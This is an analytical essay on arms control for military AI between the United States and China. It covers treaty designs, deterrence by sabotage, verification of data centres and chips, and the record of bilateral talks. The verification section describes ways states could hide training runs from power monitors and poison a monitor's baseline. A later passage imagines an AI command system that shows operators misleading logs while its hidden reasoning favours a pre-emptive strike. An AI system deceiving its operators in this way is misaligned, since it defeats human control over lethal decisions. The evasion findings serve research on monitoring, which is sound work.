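| **Cap on autonomous weapons** | Vehicles or munitions of a defined type | The armed forces of each party | Holding more than the quota | Better software, or weapons just outside the definition |
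| **Ban on a use** | Acts, such as attacks that no person approved | Each party's forces and anyone acting for it | A single such act | Building and testing the weapon without using it |
| **Ceiling on compute** | Chips, weighted by performance | Companies as well as armed forces | Excess or undeclared chips | More efficient models |
| **Halt to advanced training** | Operations used in training, or what the model can do | Anyone who trains a model | A run beyond the threshold | Specialised models, or more use of existing ones |

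Small drones are harder to limit by number than battleships. If the United States and China each agreed to keep no more than 10,000 autonomous attack drones, either could still own another 200,000 remotely piloted ones with the same cameras and processors, and install the targeting software in a crisis. The cap would therefore have to cover every drone that could become autonomous, including many that small workshops assemble from commercial parts.

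A cap on large vehicles would be more practical. Negotiators could, for example, limit uncrewed warships of more than 50 tons, which satellites can photograph in harbour. Navies would then build 49-ton boats, but those would carry less fuel and fewer missiles than 500-ton ones, so the cap would still have some effect. It would not limit improvements in software, however. If an update raised the share of boats that hit their targets from 20% to 40%, 1,000 boats could hit as many targets as 2,000 did before.

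A ban on a particular use avoids the problem of counting weapons. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes a proposal to ban the "human-independent use" of autonomous weapons. A state could own any number of them as long as a person took part whenever it used one. Scher and colleagues suggest that, as an early step, the United States and China could promise not to be the first to launch AI-driven cyberattacks on power grids, financial systems, hospitals or elections. To prove a breach, the victim would have to show both who was responsible and that AI had driven the attack, so a promise not to attack hospitals with any kind of software would be easier to judge.

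### Why some limits lasted

In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth of CNAS reviewed past attempts to limit weapons and grouped the reasons for success and failure into desirability and feasibility. Desirability depends on how useful a weapon is militarily compared with how horrible people think it is. Feasibility depends on whether the rule is clear, whether the parties can tell if others are following it, and how many countries have to take part. They concluded that a ban on all military AI would probably fail but that narrower limits might work.

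*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) also puts clear rules first among the conditions for success. No outside authority can force a state to keep an arms control agreement, so agreements generally depend on the threat that if one state stops complying, others will too. A vague rule weakens that threat, because each side can accuse the other of breaking it first. "No gas" is a clear rule, but sparing cities from bombing, which several governments also hoped to do before the Second World War, was less clear. Bombers aiming at factories and docks hit houses, and each raid gave the other side a reason to go further.

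States agreed to ban blinding lasers in 1995 under very favourable conditions. Armies had other ways to disable soldiers, the injury horrified people, and governments acted before the weapon was in wide use. The ban covers only lasers specifically designed to blind, so armies could keep their lasers for measuring distances and guiding bombs.

Most military AI does badly on these tests. It is very useful, and much of it, such as software that sorts satellite images, horrifies few people the way mustard gas does. Outsiders cannot easily tell permitted software from forbidden software. The number of countries involved depends on what the limit covers, since dozens can make drones but only a few can make the most advanced chips.

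Fujimoto and Benz, who work at an American government laboratory, add that companies rather than governments are driving AI and that the technology may change before diplomats finish negotiating. They think that "the timing for AI arms control may not be now" and would start with confidence-building measures. Even limits on weapons that states can count have been hard to maintain. New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear warheads, expired in February 2026.

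### Ceilings on compute

Large data centres are AI's closest equivalent to battleships. Scher and colleagues measure their computing power in H100s, Nvidia chips widely used to train AI. They think a site equivalent to 100,000 H100s is hard to hide because of its size and electricity use, and that intelligence agencies could probably find one equivalent to 10,000. They are unsure about sites equivalent to 1,000 and expect those below 100 to be quite difficult to find.

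To be effective, a ceiling on military computing power would have to cover each country's total stock of chips, including commercial ones, because the armed forces could rent those in an emergency. It would also have to limit the chips' combined performance, because a country held only to a fixed number of chips could double its computing power by replacing old ones with ones twice as fast.

Countries would then compete on efficiency. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued, a country under a fixed ceiling could, after three years, train models that would have needed 27 times as much compute at the start.

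Other proposals limit individual training runs instead of stocks of chips. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) records disagreement over whether to count only the initial training or also later improvements to the model and the computation it uses in operation. Suppose the ceiling is 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and a developer spends 8 × 10²³ on initial training and 4 × 10²³ on improvements. The model exceeds the ceiling only if the improvements count. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) contains a draft treaty that would require governments to meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the threshold, which would help it keep up with more efficient methods.

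A limit on the computing power used to train AI would affect the large general-purpose models that can plan cyberattacks or summarise intelligence for commanders. It could leave the competition in drones almost untouched, because a drone model that only has to recognise a landing ship needs far less training.

### A draft treaty to halt advanced AI

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit. They believe that superintelligence built with anything like current methods could kill everyone, and their draft treaty aims to prevent that rather than to limit weapons. It is still one of the most detailed proposals for restraining AI development in both countries, though they acknowledge that its numbers are guesses.

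| What the draft covers | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Training that needs no permission | Up to 10²² operations |
| Training that American and Chinese inspectors must approve | 10²² to 10²⁴ operations |
| Training that the draft bans | Above 10²⁴ operations |
| Further training of existing models that the draft bans | Above 10²³ operations |
| Chips that owners must keep at declared and monitored sites | Any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s |

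The ban would start at about a third of the computation used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024. Like the naval treaty, the draft sets its limit below what the leading powers already have, although it would let people keep using existing models. Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it.

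Sixteen H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. At the same rate, a hidden site with 1,000 of them would reach 10²⁴ in about 12 days, and Scher and colleagues are unsure whether anyone could find a site that size. A training run of 10²⁴ operations would break the draft treaty but probably come nowhere near producing superintelligence. A run 100 times larger would take the same site more than three years, unless its engineers found more efficient methods. The draft therefore also bans research into more efficient training, and this ban may be its most intrusive provision.

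The United States and China would run the treaty through an executive council, which could later admit other members. Each country would have 120 days to list its larger clusters and move them to declared sites. If the council found a violation, it could demand closer monitoring, take away hardware or call for sanctions. As a last resort, any party with credible evidence of a forbidden project could take "Protective Actions", including cyber sabotage, the seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres. These could also target countries that had never joined. A country could leave only after giving 12 months' notice and giving up or disabling its larger clusters.

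The enforcement rules have a serious gap. The council decides by consensus and must approve any inspection of a suspected secret site, so the United States or China could veto an inspection of its own territory. But a country doesn't need the council's approval to take Protective Actions. If China blocked an inspection, the United States would have to choose between leaving its suspicions unresolved and attacking on the evidence it had. Under the draft, parties are not to treat a justified attack as aggression, but a government whose data centre had been attacked would be unlikely to agree that the attack was justified.

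The rules on training, chips and research do not limit drones. A state could follow every rule and still keep building uncrewed boats, training small targeting models and using its existing large models more widely.

Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for such a treaty does not exist. They outline a process that starts with joint declarations, information exchanges and secure channels between officials, and introduces limits only in the third stage. The Lima statement and the incident channel agreed in September 2026 resemble some of the earlier steps, but neither government has started to negotiate a ceiling.

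### Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI

A state might try to restrain its rival without a treaty by threatening to wreck its most dangerous AI projects. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed this in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They argued that no great power would let a rival turn a lead in AI into permanent dominance. It would first spy on the rival's project, then sabotage it covertly, then attack it openly with cyber weapons, and finally bomb the data centres. If both sides expected this, neither would try to get superintelligence first. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang called this stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the "mutual assured destruction" of nuclear strategy.

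In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) answered critics of MAIM and explained how it differs from mutual assured destruction. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, whereas under MAIM a state would act before its rival finished its AI project, much as Israel and the United States have tried to stop Iran's nuclear programme. Hendrycks and Khoja's main example of a red line is an "intelligence recursion", in which a large number of AI systems design their successors without human researchers. States could keep competing below that line.

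A basic version of MAIM would not require a signed agreement, but Hendrycks and Khoja want governments to discuss their red lines, agree on ways to check each other's projects and avoid protecting data centres so heavily that rivals see it as a threat.

### Recognising when a rival has crossed the line

Suppose AI systems do 30% of the research at a leading American laboratory this year, 50% next year and 80% the year after. Chinese officials would have to decide from estimates alone which figure justified an attack. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, contrast this gradual change with a nuclear launch, which is sudden and unmistakable. They also think a state could hide its progress underground or spread the work over many sites.

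MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) points out that a model built to write better software will probably be better at AI research too, so a company could approach the line without meaning to. If the final stage took only days or weeks, rivals might notice it too late. The proposal is also circular, because the threat of sabotage is supposed to make a rival open its projects to inspection, but a state needs to see inside those projects to know when to carry out the threat.

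Hendrycks and Khoja reply that, in most projections, a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to act. They also argue that a red line doesn't have to be exact. American generals have suggested that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without defining "sufficiently", and no rival has tested the threshold. Governments could make their red lines clearer over time by talking to each other.

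The comparison with cyberattacks is only partly convincing, because vague threats work better when the forbidden act is obvious to the people committing it. A state that shuts down another country's power grid knows it has done something drastic, but engineers who raise the share of automated research from 50% to 55% may consider the change routine.

### Sabotage and escalation

An attack on a data centre could start the war that deterrence is meant to prevent. Wildeford and Delaney note that in 2018 the United States said it might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders might then choose to risk American dominance rather than nuclear war, and the United States, expecting this, could ignore their threats. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if AI projects became very resistant to hackers and saboteurs, only the threat of missile strikes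 would remain, and the stand-off would be dangerously unstable.

Sabotage might also do too little damage. MIRI's essay estimates that Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. AI developers can restart a damaged training run from a saved copy. In the war games the essay describes, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's projects, but both projects carried on at a slower pace.

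Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND argued that a state which gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so it may as well try. In an invented example, winning is worth 10 to a government, giving up is worth 0, and having its project sabotaged is worth −1. Racing is then worthwhile on average unless the chance of successful sabotage is above 91%. If the rival would also attack ports and power stations, making failure worth −10, any chance above 50% would be enough to deter the government. MIRI reached the same conclusion in its essay, arguing that because sabotage will probably only delay a project, the threat would have to include much wider punishment, which makes escalation more likely.

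Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the danger comes from the race itself, since states would be tempted to attack a rival close to superintelligence even if nobody had written about MAIM. They argue that small, clearly signalled acts of sabotage would at least give the rival a chance to stop, and that slowing a project is useful even if it continues. They add that a state that spends heavily on protecting its data centres has less to spend on research and reveals its intentions.

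As its proponents argue, MAIM probably did not create the temptation to attack, but it is less clear that it would make that temptation less dangerous. A small act of sabotage works as a warning only if the victim recognises it as sabotage, knows who did it and understands what would make it stop. A training run could also fail because of an ordinary fault, and governments that struggle to explain a collision between patrol boats would also struggle to tell sabotage from a fault.

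MIRI's essay recommends earlier red lines that are easier to monitor, such as the production of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. Its later draft treaty also allows strikes as a last resort, so MIRI and the defenders of MAIM disagree mostly about how early the line should come and whether governments should agree on it first. MIRI has the better case on both points, because a data centre is much easier to see than a change in how its owners do research. But an earlier line would also mean giving up more of AI's benefits, which is a large part of why no government has accepted one.

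Some researchers at RAND would rather reduce what a state would lose by coming second. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr prefers mutual restraint, assurance and resilience to threats of preventive war. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also emphasise resilience, and want to avoid disrupting American technological progress. If each country believed its nuclear forces and power grid could survive a rival's breakthrough, winning might be worth 3 instead of 10 in the example above, and a 75% chance of successful sabotage would be enough to deter a race. Both countries would also have less reason to attack. Either could start strengthening its defences alone, though its rival might see this as preparation for a first strike.

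## Checking compliance without exposing military secrets

A government that limits its AI forces will want proof that its rival has done the same. Inspectors could provide it, but an inspector who confirms that a base holds no forbidden weapons will also notice how much ammunition is there and which radar is broken. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that this side effect is the main reason states so seldom limit their arms.

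### What an agreement has to satisfy

Coe and Vaynman think fear of cheating, the usual explanation for why arms control fails, can't be the only reason, because a state could let inspectors go anywhere at any time, and its rival would then have no need to trust it. In their mathematical model, two rivals could always reach a deal, however tempting the forbidden weapon was, if inspections revealed nothing except whether a state was cheating. The basic model has one state arming and the other watching, but they show in an appendix that the main results hold when both can arm.

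Real inspections reveal more than that, so monitoring must be good enough to deter cheating without revealing so much that the inspecting state would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the agreement. It could do so by attacking or by building weapons aimed at its rival's weak points. The conflict between these two requirements is called the *transparency-security trade-off*.

Suppose a state gains 10 by cheating undetected and loses 20 if its rival detects it. If d is the probability of detection, the expected gain from cheating is 10(1 − d) − 20d, or 10 − 30d, which falls to zero when d reaches 1/3. Inspections can therefore remove the incentive to cheat even if they miss two violations in three. But if those inspections expose secrets worth 6 to the inspected state, and the agreement is worth only 4 to it, the state will refuse. A method that detects cheating equally often but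 exposes secrets worth only 3 would leave the state better off by 1, so a deal becomes possible.

Slow programmes are easier to deter because the chance of detection builds up over time. If inspectors have a 13% chance of catching a secret programme in any one year, a programme that takes one night will almost certainly go undetected, but one that takes three years has a 34% chance of being caught, which is just enough to deter it.

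Detection also has to lead to punishment. NIPP (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, argues that Washington is typically "loath to call out and seriously act upon" violations because it wants to protect the negotiating process. If a state keeps its 10 whenever its rival doesn't respond, and the rival acts on only half the cheating it detects, inspectors must catch 2/3 of cheating to deter it, instead of 1/3. If the rival acts on less than a third, even perfect inspections won't deter anyone. Washington does sometimes act. It accused Russia in 2014 of breaking the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty and left the treaty in 2019, but by then Russia had deployed the banned missile.

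### Inspections in Iraq, Britain and the Soviet Union

Iraq had suspended its weapons of mass destruction programmes by 1996 and had no such weapons when the United States invaded in 2003. Saddam Hussein still obstructed inspectors. To be sure he was disarmed, the inspectors needed access to his palaces, which were big enough to hide weapons work but were also his homes. They also needed to question the Special Security Office, which had concealed the weapons programmes and guarded him. The United States was trying to overthrow him at the time, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Senior officials in Washington took his obstruction as evidence that he had something to hide.

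Between the world wars, limits on land and air forces would have required inspections, since a country could quickly turn civilian aircraft into bombers. The British Admiralty feared that inspectors would discover how small its stocks of war material were, which the First Lord called the "bareness of the cupboard". France might then have stopped believing Britain's promise to help defend it against Germany. The naval treaties avoided this problem because spies and newspapers could track battleships without inspections.

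In the early 1980s the United States proposed letting inspectors visit any Soviet missile facility at any time. American officials eventually realised that they couldn't accept the same terms, because Soviet inspectors would learn about American stealth technology and radar. They later proposed access to a single missile factory, with a sensor that could show whether a missile leaving it was banned without revealing the design of the others. Fujimoto and Benz describe another device from the same treaty, which measured neutrons to distinguish the banned SS-20 missile from the permitted SS-25, because the two looked identical from outside.

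These instruments are the best model for checking AI, since each measured one thing and revealed little else. They helped produce the INF Treaty, but it also came about because Soviet leaders had concluded that their generals were resisting inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence, and that a little embarrassment would not weaken the country. Coe and Vaynman's cases fit their theory well, but they chose the cases themselves, and it is hard to separate the effect of the trade-off from that of the political changes around it.

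### Why AI is harder to inspect than missiles

Nearly every weapon is related to some civilian technology, yet states have managed to limit some of these technologies and not others. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023), which examines 24 technologies, explains the difference by two factors. The first is whether outsiders can tell military from civilian uses, which determines how closely they need to look. The second is how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology, which determines how much else outsiders will see.

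| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles since about 1970: few obstacles to a deal | Warships and armoured vehicles: deals that rely on intelligence or restricted inspections |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear technology: intrusive inspections that states can tolerate | Drones, cyber weapons and modern biotechnology: the "dead zone" |

Nuclear inspectors have to go inside a plant, because the same equipment can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb. But they learn little about the country's tanks or aircraft, so governments have put up with them. Other technologies fall in a "dead zone," where inspectors would have to look closely to check compliance and would learn a great deal about a country's other military capabilities. Biotechnology is the only technology in this zone covered by an arms control treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention,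 and decades of talks have failed to give that treaty a formal verification system.

Vaynman and Volpe classify drones as in the dead zone from 2006 onward. Many military drones look like civilian ones. A rival that inspected a commercial drone factory could learn how many military drones the country could build during a war and which buildings to bomb. The factory's owner might also lose trade secrets, such as the design of its drones' power systems.

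Coe and Vaynman's data exclude components and support systems, so they don't cover data centres or command software. A data centre is easy to recognise, but its military use is not, and it may hold the secrets of a dozen companies as well as those of the armed forces. A limit on all computing power would avoid the need to tell military from civilian use. Coe and Vaynman note that the interwar powers could likewise have banned all motor vehicles, which would have been easier to check but very costly to the civilian economy. Command software is the hardest case because it can look much like commercial software for tracking deliveries, and anyone who could read it closely enough to tell the difference would learn how an army finds its targets.

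Vaynman and Volpe expect efforts to limit military AI to face "insurmountable challenges". That seems too strong, because the difficulty of telling military technology from civilian has changed before. Putting Soviet military rockets in silos made them much easier to distinguish from space launchers. Civilian spacecraft became harder to distinguish from weapons in the 1970s, when a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it, and three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed. Governments could make some military AI easier to identify by designing it for inspection, but they currently have little reason to do so.

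Vaynman and Volpe suggest limiting what states do rather than what they own, for example by banning a particular use. But a rival then learns of a violation only after the damage is done.

### Why counting drones fails

A treaty might allow each country 100 autonomous attack drones and any number of remotely piloted ones. Suppose inspectors visit a depot of 1,000 drones declared as remotely piloted, count them, note the serial numbers and open a few. Each has a camera and a processor that could run target-recognition software, but the owner says, plausibly, that they are for navigation. That night, technicians install a software update, and the next day all 1,000 drones can select their own targets. The inspectors' count is still correct, but the country now has at least ten times as many autonomous drones as the treaty allows.

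The inspectors could also check the software without reading its code. They could compute a *hash*, a short string of characters that changes if the program changes, and compare it with the hash of the declared version. But the check covers only the moment of the visit, and a processor that the owner controls might return an old hash. Somebody would also have to establish that the declared version couldn't select targets. If autonomy were a setting within that program, turning it on might not change the hash.

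Another approach is to require a physical difference between weapons with and without a restricted capability. The SALT II treaty of 1979 required certain bombers to have visible features that showed whether they could carry long-range cruise missiles. A treaty could similarly limit remotely piloted drones to processors too weak to recognise targets. But armies want capable processors so that a drone can keep flying when an enemy jams its radio link.

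### Finding data centres and chips

Large data centres are difficult to hide because they have to get rid of so much heat. Researchers can estimate a site's capacity within fairly narrow margins by combining images of its chillers with building permits and hardware specifications, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), lists other features that analysts can identify in 50-centimetre-resolution images, such as electrical substations and rows of backup generators. A similar building with only lorries and loading bays around it is probably a warehouse.

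Satellites can't show the type or number of chips inside a data centre, and they can easily miss smaller sites. Epoch AI, quoted in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, says there are many data centres below 100 megawatts that could together hold significant computing power, and that even a perfect analysis might not reveal who was using a site. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) puts the limit of reliable satellite detection lower, at about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100 chips. MIRI's draft treaty would require owners to declare any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s.

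A state could try to hide a data center underwater or underground. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that a secret undersea site with the computing power of 100,000 H100s is technically feasible, but that large training runs need constant hands-on maintenance, which is extremely difficult underwater. Satellites would also have a good chance of spotting the construction. An underground site would be much easier to maintain and to disguise as a mine or civil engineering project, but it might be easier to find once it was running.

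A *chip registry* records where each chip is and who owns it. New chips are easier to track because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all the most advanced processors, and only three firms make the special memory they need. Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors could follow every new AI chip from the factory to a monitored site. Chips already in use are harder to track. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, and Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that hundreds of thousands to millions have no known owner. Even a registry that was 99% complete would miss about 200,000 chips, enough for two very large data centres.

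A chip's response time could also help verify its location. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a method in which servers at known places send a chip a message and time its reply. Nothing travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds can't be more than 1,500 kilometres from the server. The chip signs its reply with a secret key. If its owner extracted the key, another device could answer in its place, so the method needs chips that are more secure against tampering than those on sale today.

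### Checking what known chips are doing

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they still need to know whether anyone is using them for a forbidden training run. Electricity use is one clue. When thousands of chips train a model together, they typically pause about once a second to exchange results. This makes their power use rise and fall in a regular rhythm, which doesn't happen when chips answer users' questions.

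As of April 2026, nobody had published a false-alarm rate for detecting training in this way, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). Two studies have since done so. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated a meter on a data centre's main supply. When the operator made no attempt to hide training, the meter readings revealed at least 96% of training runs, with a 1% false-alarm rate for each five-minute observation. Of eight ways to hide training, only varying the amount of work in each step very widely was effective. It concealed training in up to 73% of observations, but a full day of monitoring still caught at least 87% of these runs. In small-scale tests, hiding training this way required 93% to 267% more computation to produce an equally good model.

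The second study, Kimpson's *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026), used real hardware. Kimpson clamped a sensor to the power supply of a single Nvidia H200 chip, recorded the current during permitted work, and then monitored for readings that didn't match. The monitor detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among ordinary use, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, a data centre that monitored 10,000 chips separately would have about 1,100 false alarms an hour, so inspectors would need some way to combine the readings. Coe and Vaynman's model shows why frequent false alarms matter, since they would punish states that were keeping the agreement.

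The monitor works only if the owner runs nothing but permitted work during the initial recording. Kimpson set the alarm threshold using 340 samples of permitted work. If the owner slipped in 18 five-second samples of training at that stage, the monitor completely missed one kind of hidden training and gave no sign of a problem. Kimpson also didn't test an opponent who adapted to evade the detector. The results are promising for such cheap equipment, but they come from one chip and a simulation.

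These proposals also cover AI training in general rather than military uses specifically. A power meter can't show whether a model sorts medical scans or radar images, and running a finished targeting model would count as ordinary use.

*On-chip records* could reveal more. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) propose that chips use built-in security features to keep traces of the models and code they run. A trusted system would later analyse these traces confidentially. They think this could eventually leave the smallest margin of error of any method. Some chips already have basic versions of these features, but a hostile government would have much more time and money to defeat them than an ordinary hacker, and it might have influence over the manufacturer. China and the United States would also each have to trust chips designed in the other country.

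Devices outside the chip avoid part of this problem. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* describes taps that intercept data travelling between servers, so that an automated system could confirm that only approved models were running and report nothing else. Such a system would act as a neutral inspector, which Coe and Vaynman suggest as one way to ease the trade-off. But as with any neutral inspector, each government would have to be sure that the other hadn't infiltrated it, as the CIA infiltrated the weapons inspections in Iraq.

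Inspectors could also audit a data centre's declared work. A site with 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. MIRI's draft treaty bans training runs of 10²⁴ operations or more, and a run of that size would take about 280,000 chip-hours. To rule out such a run, the owner would have to account for at least 96% of the month's total. Inspectors could then re-run a sample of the declared jobs to check that the results match. If ten jobs out of 1,000 were false, re-running 40 at random would expose at least one about a third of the time, just enough to deter cheating in the earlier example.

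Re-running a job requires handling the model and its data, so Scher and Thiergart would do it in a data centre that both governments trust, but none exists yet. An owner might also design a false job to produce the right result when inspectors repeat it, and Baker and colleagues list detecting such tricks as an unsolved problem. Commercial laboratories might accept the risk of exposure, but an army would be much less likely to hand over the radar images it uses to recognise enemy ships.

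All of this work concerns thousands of chips running for months, and a small model for a drone could escape it entirely.

### Inspectors and records of human decisions

Most of these technical methods need years of development, but people could start inspecting data centres now. Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often replace missing technology. Inspectors could count chips, install cameras to make sure none leave, and restrict the connections between groups of chips so that the groups can run existing models but can't easily train a large one together. As a last resort, inspectors could have the power cut off and check that it stays off. A state could still fail to declare a site or move equipment before a visit. Short-notice inspections make that harder but carry a greater risk of exposing secrets.

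Baker and colleagues would add interviews and protected ways for staff to report violations. These measures need no new technology, and an engineer might reveal a software update that no satellite could see. Their value depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are.

None of this would show whether an army was keeping a pledge of human control. To check that, each side could keep a *tamper-evident log* of its officers' decisions. Every entry would record who approved an attack, when, and on what information, along with a hash of the previous entry. If anyone altered an old entry, its hash would no longer match the one stored in the next entry. If the army sent its latest hash to a rival or a neutral body each day, it couldn't quietly rewrite the record later, and the hash would reveal nothing about its targets.

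After a disputed strike, the army could open the relevant entry and let its rival check that it matched the chain of hashes. A missing entry would be suspicious. The recorded times would also show whether one officer had approved 400 targets in a single shift. Software developers have used such chains for years and the mathematics is reliable, but no rival armed forces appear to have tested them on military orders.

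A log proves only that nobody has changed an entry, not that the entry was true. Software could record approvals in an officer's name, or the army could run a second system with no log. Fujimoto and Benz imagine an AI nuclear command system that shows its operators logs of secure exchanges with an ally's command system, while its hidden reasoning discounts the ally's confirmation and favours a pre-emptive strike. Logs would work best for attacks the rival can see for itself, because the rival would know which entries to ask for.

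### The call for AI researchers to help

Fujimoto and Benz argued in June 2026 that AI researchers should take a leading role in arms control research, because diplomats can't define or measure the risks of military AI without their help. They want researchers to define dangerous capabilities, work out which parts of an AI system rivals could share with inspectors, and build safeguards that resist tampering. They also want AI conferences to help form a consensus on policy. They cite as one precedent the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed nuclear weapons.

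Technical work could make a difference. Within eight months, a handful of researchers took power monitoring from having no published false-alarm rate to a test on real hardware. The INF sensors also show that a better instrument can make an inspection acceptable to a state that would otherwise refuse it.

Fujimoto and Benz's proposal to monitor computing power only in military AI is less convincing. They hope to spare civilian developers, but an army could rent unmonitored commercial chips. The proposal would also send inspectors to military data centres, where checking compliance would expose the most secrets. Fujimoto and Benz suspect that computing power is a better guide to risk in military systems than in civilian ones, and call for research to find out. They might be right about large models that help plan campaigns, but probably not about drones.

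New tools also can't make governments willing to use them. Fujimoto and Benz acknowledge that persuading the leading military powers to open up their AI systems currently looks "insurmountable". Sun (2026), in *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation*, expects mutual transparency about nuclear weapons and other strategic systems to be difficult in the near term. But tools take years to develop, so if governments waited for relations to improve before starting, they would have little to offer except intrusive visits.

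A sensible first project would be to build a device that confirms a drone is running a declared version of its software and reveals nothing else. American and Chinese researchers could each try to fool the device using commercial drones, which would expose no military secrets.

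## What the bilateral talks have covered and left out

American and Chinese officials are not known to have discussed a device of that kind, or any other way of inspecting each other's military AI. The table lists eight meetings since 2023 at which AI came up. Only the Geneva meeting was entirely about AI, and only Lima and Shenzhen led to commitments about its military use. So far, only the American account of the Shenzhen meeting is available.

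| Meeting | Led by | Outcome on AI | Military AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Woodside**, November 2023 | Biden and Xi | Agreement to hold government talks | Not in the published outcome |
| **Geneva**, May 2024 | White House and State Department officials; Chinese foreign ministry | None | Accounts differ |
| **Lima**, November 2024 | Biden and Xi | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Yes |
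| **Busan, South Korea**, October 2025 | Trump and Xi | None | No sign of it |
| **Beijing**, May 2026 | Trump and Xi | Agreement to start a new dialogue | No sign of it |
| **New York**, September 2026 | Bessent and He Lifeng | American proposal for incident notification | No sign of it |
| **Washington**, September 2026 | Trump and Xi | SI Dialogue and incident channel | Only military crisis communications, as a separate item |
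| **Shenzhen**, November 2026 | Trump and Xi | Human involvement in military decisions | Yes, according to Bessent |

### Woodside

When Biden and Xi met in Woodside, California, they agreed that their governments would hold talks on the risks of advanced AI and, separately, that their armed forces would resume the contacts China had cut off in 2022. They did not pledge to keep AI out of autonomous weapons and the control of nuclear warheads, although the *South China Morning Post* had reported a few days earlier that they would. Since then, the two governments have mostly kept AI and military affairs separate in their talks.

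Arms control officials from the two countries had met in Washington nine days earlier, for the first time in nearly five years. Countries would normally negotiate a limit on military AI in talks like those, but China suspended them in July 2024 to protest American arms sales to Taiwan. That left the AI talks as the more promising venue.

### Geneva

The Geneva meeting took place on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department led the American team. Yang Tao, who ran the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese one. American officials told reporters beforehand that they expected no specific results and would not negotiate over export controls.

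The two governments published separate accounts, which Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* compares. The Americans called the talks "candid and constructive" and said they had raised the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese called them "in-depth, professional, and constructive" and said they had objected to American restrictions on China's AI industry, which include export controls on chips. China wanted the United Nations to play the central role in governing AI, while the United States spoke more loosely of building a global consensus. The talks produced no joint statement or joint project.

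It is unclear how much of the day went to military AI. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) write in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* that the meeting "focused on AI military applications", which is a stronger claim than the official accounts support. Neither government mentioned them in its account, and Geopolitechs thinks that "misuse" probably meant surveillance, disinformation and human rights abuses. Military AI very likely came up, though, because less than two weeks earlier an American official had publicly urged China and Russia to promise that only humans would decide to use nuclear weapons.

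MacCarthy and Schonander also describe the delegations as mismatched. They say the United States sent technical experts and China sent political and foreign policy officials, so the discussion drifted into politics and trade. According to Geopolitechs, China's science and industry ministries, planning agency and internet regulator also took part, but in a supporting role. Beijing treated the meeting largely as a way to steady the whole relationship, as it had once treated climate talks, while Washington wanted to manage specific security risks. If that is right, more engineers on the Chinese side would not have changed the conversation much, because the foreign ministry would still have set the agenda.

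That August the two governments agreed to hold a second round at a suitable time, but they had not held it when Biden left office.

### Lima and Busan

The Geneva meeting may still have led to the Lima statement six months later. AI Safety China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* credits the meeting with producing it, but MacCarthy and Schonander argue that each government had already decided for its own reasons to keep people in charge of nuclear weapons, and that diplomats negotiated only when and where to say so.

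Even so, CNAS thought the statement took a year of hard diplomacy. Both descriptions could be accurate, since two governments can need a year to say together what each already intends to do. If so, an agreement that required either to give something up would presumably take much longer.

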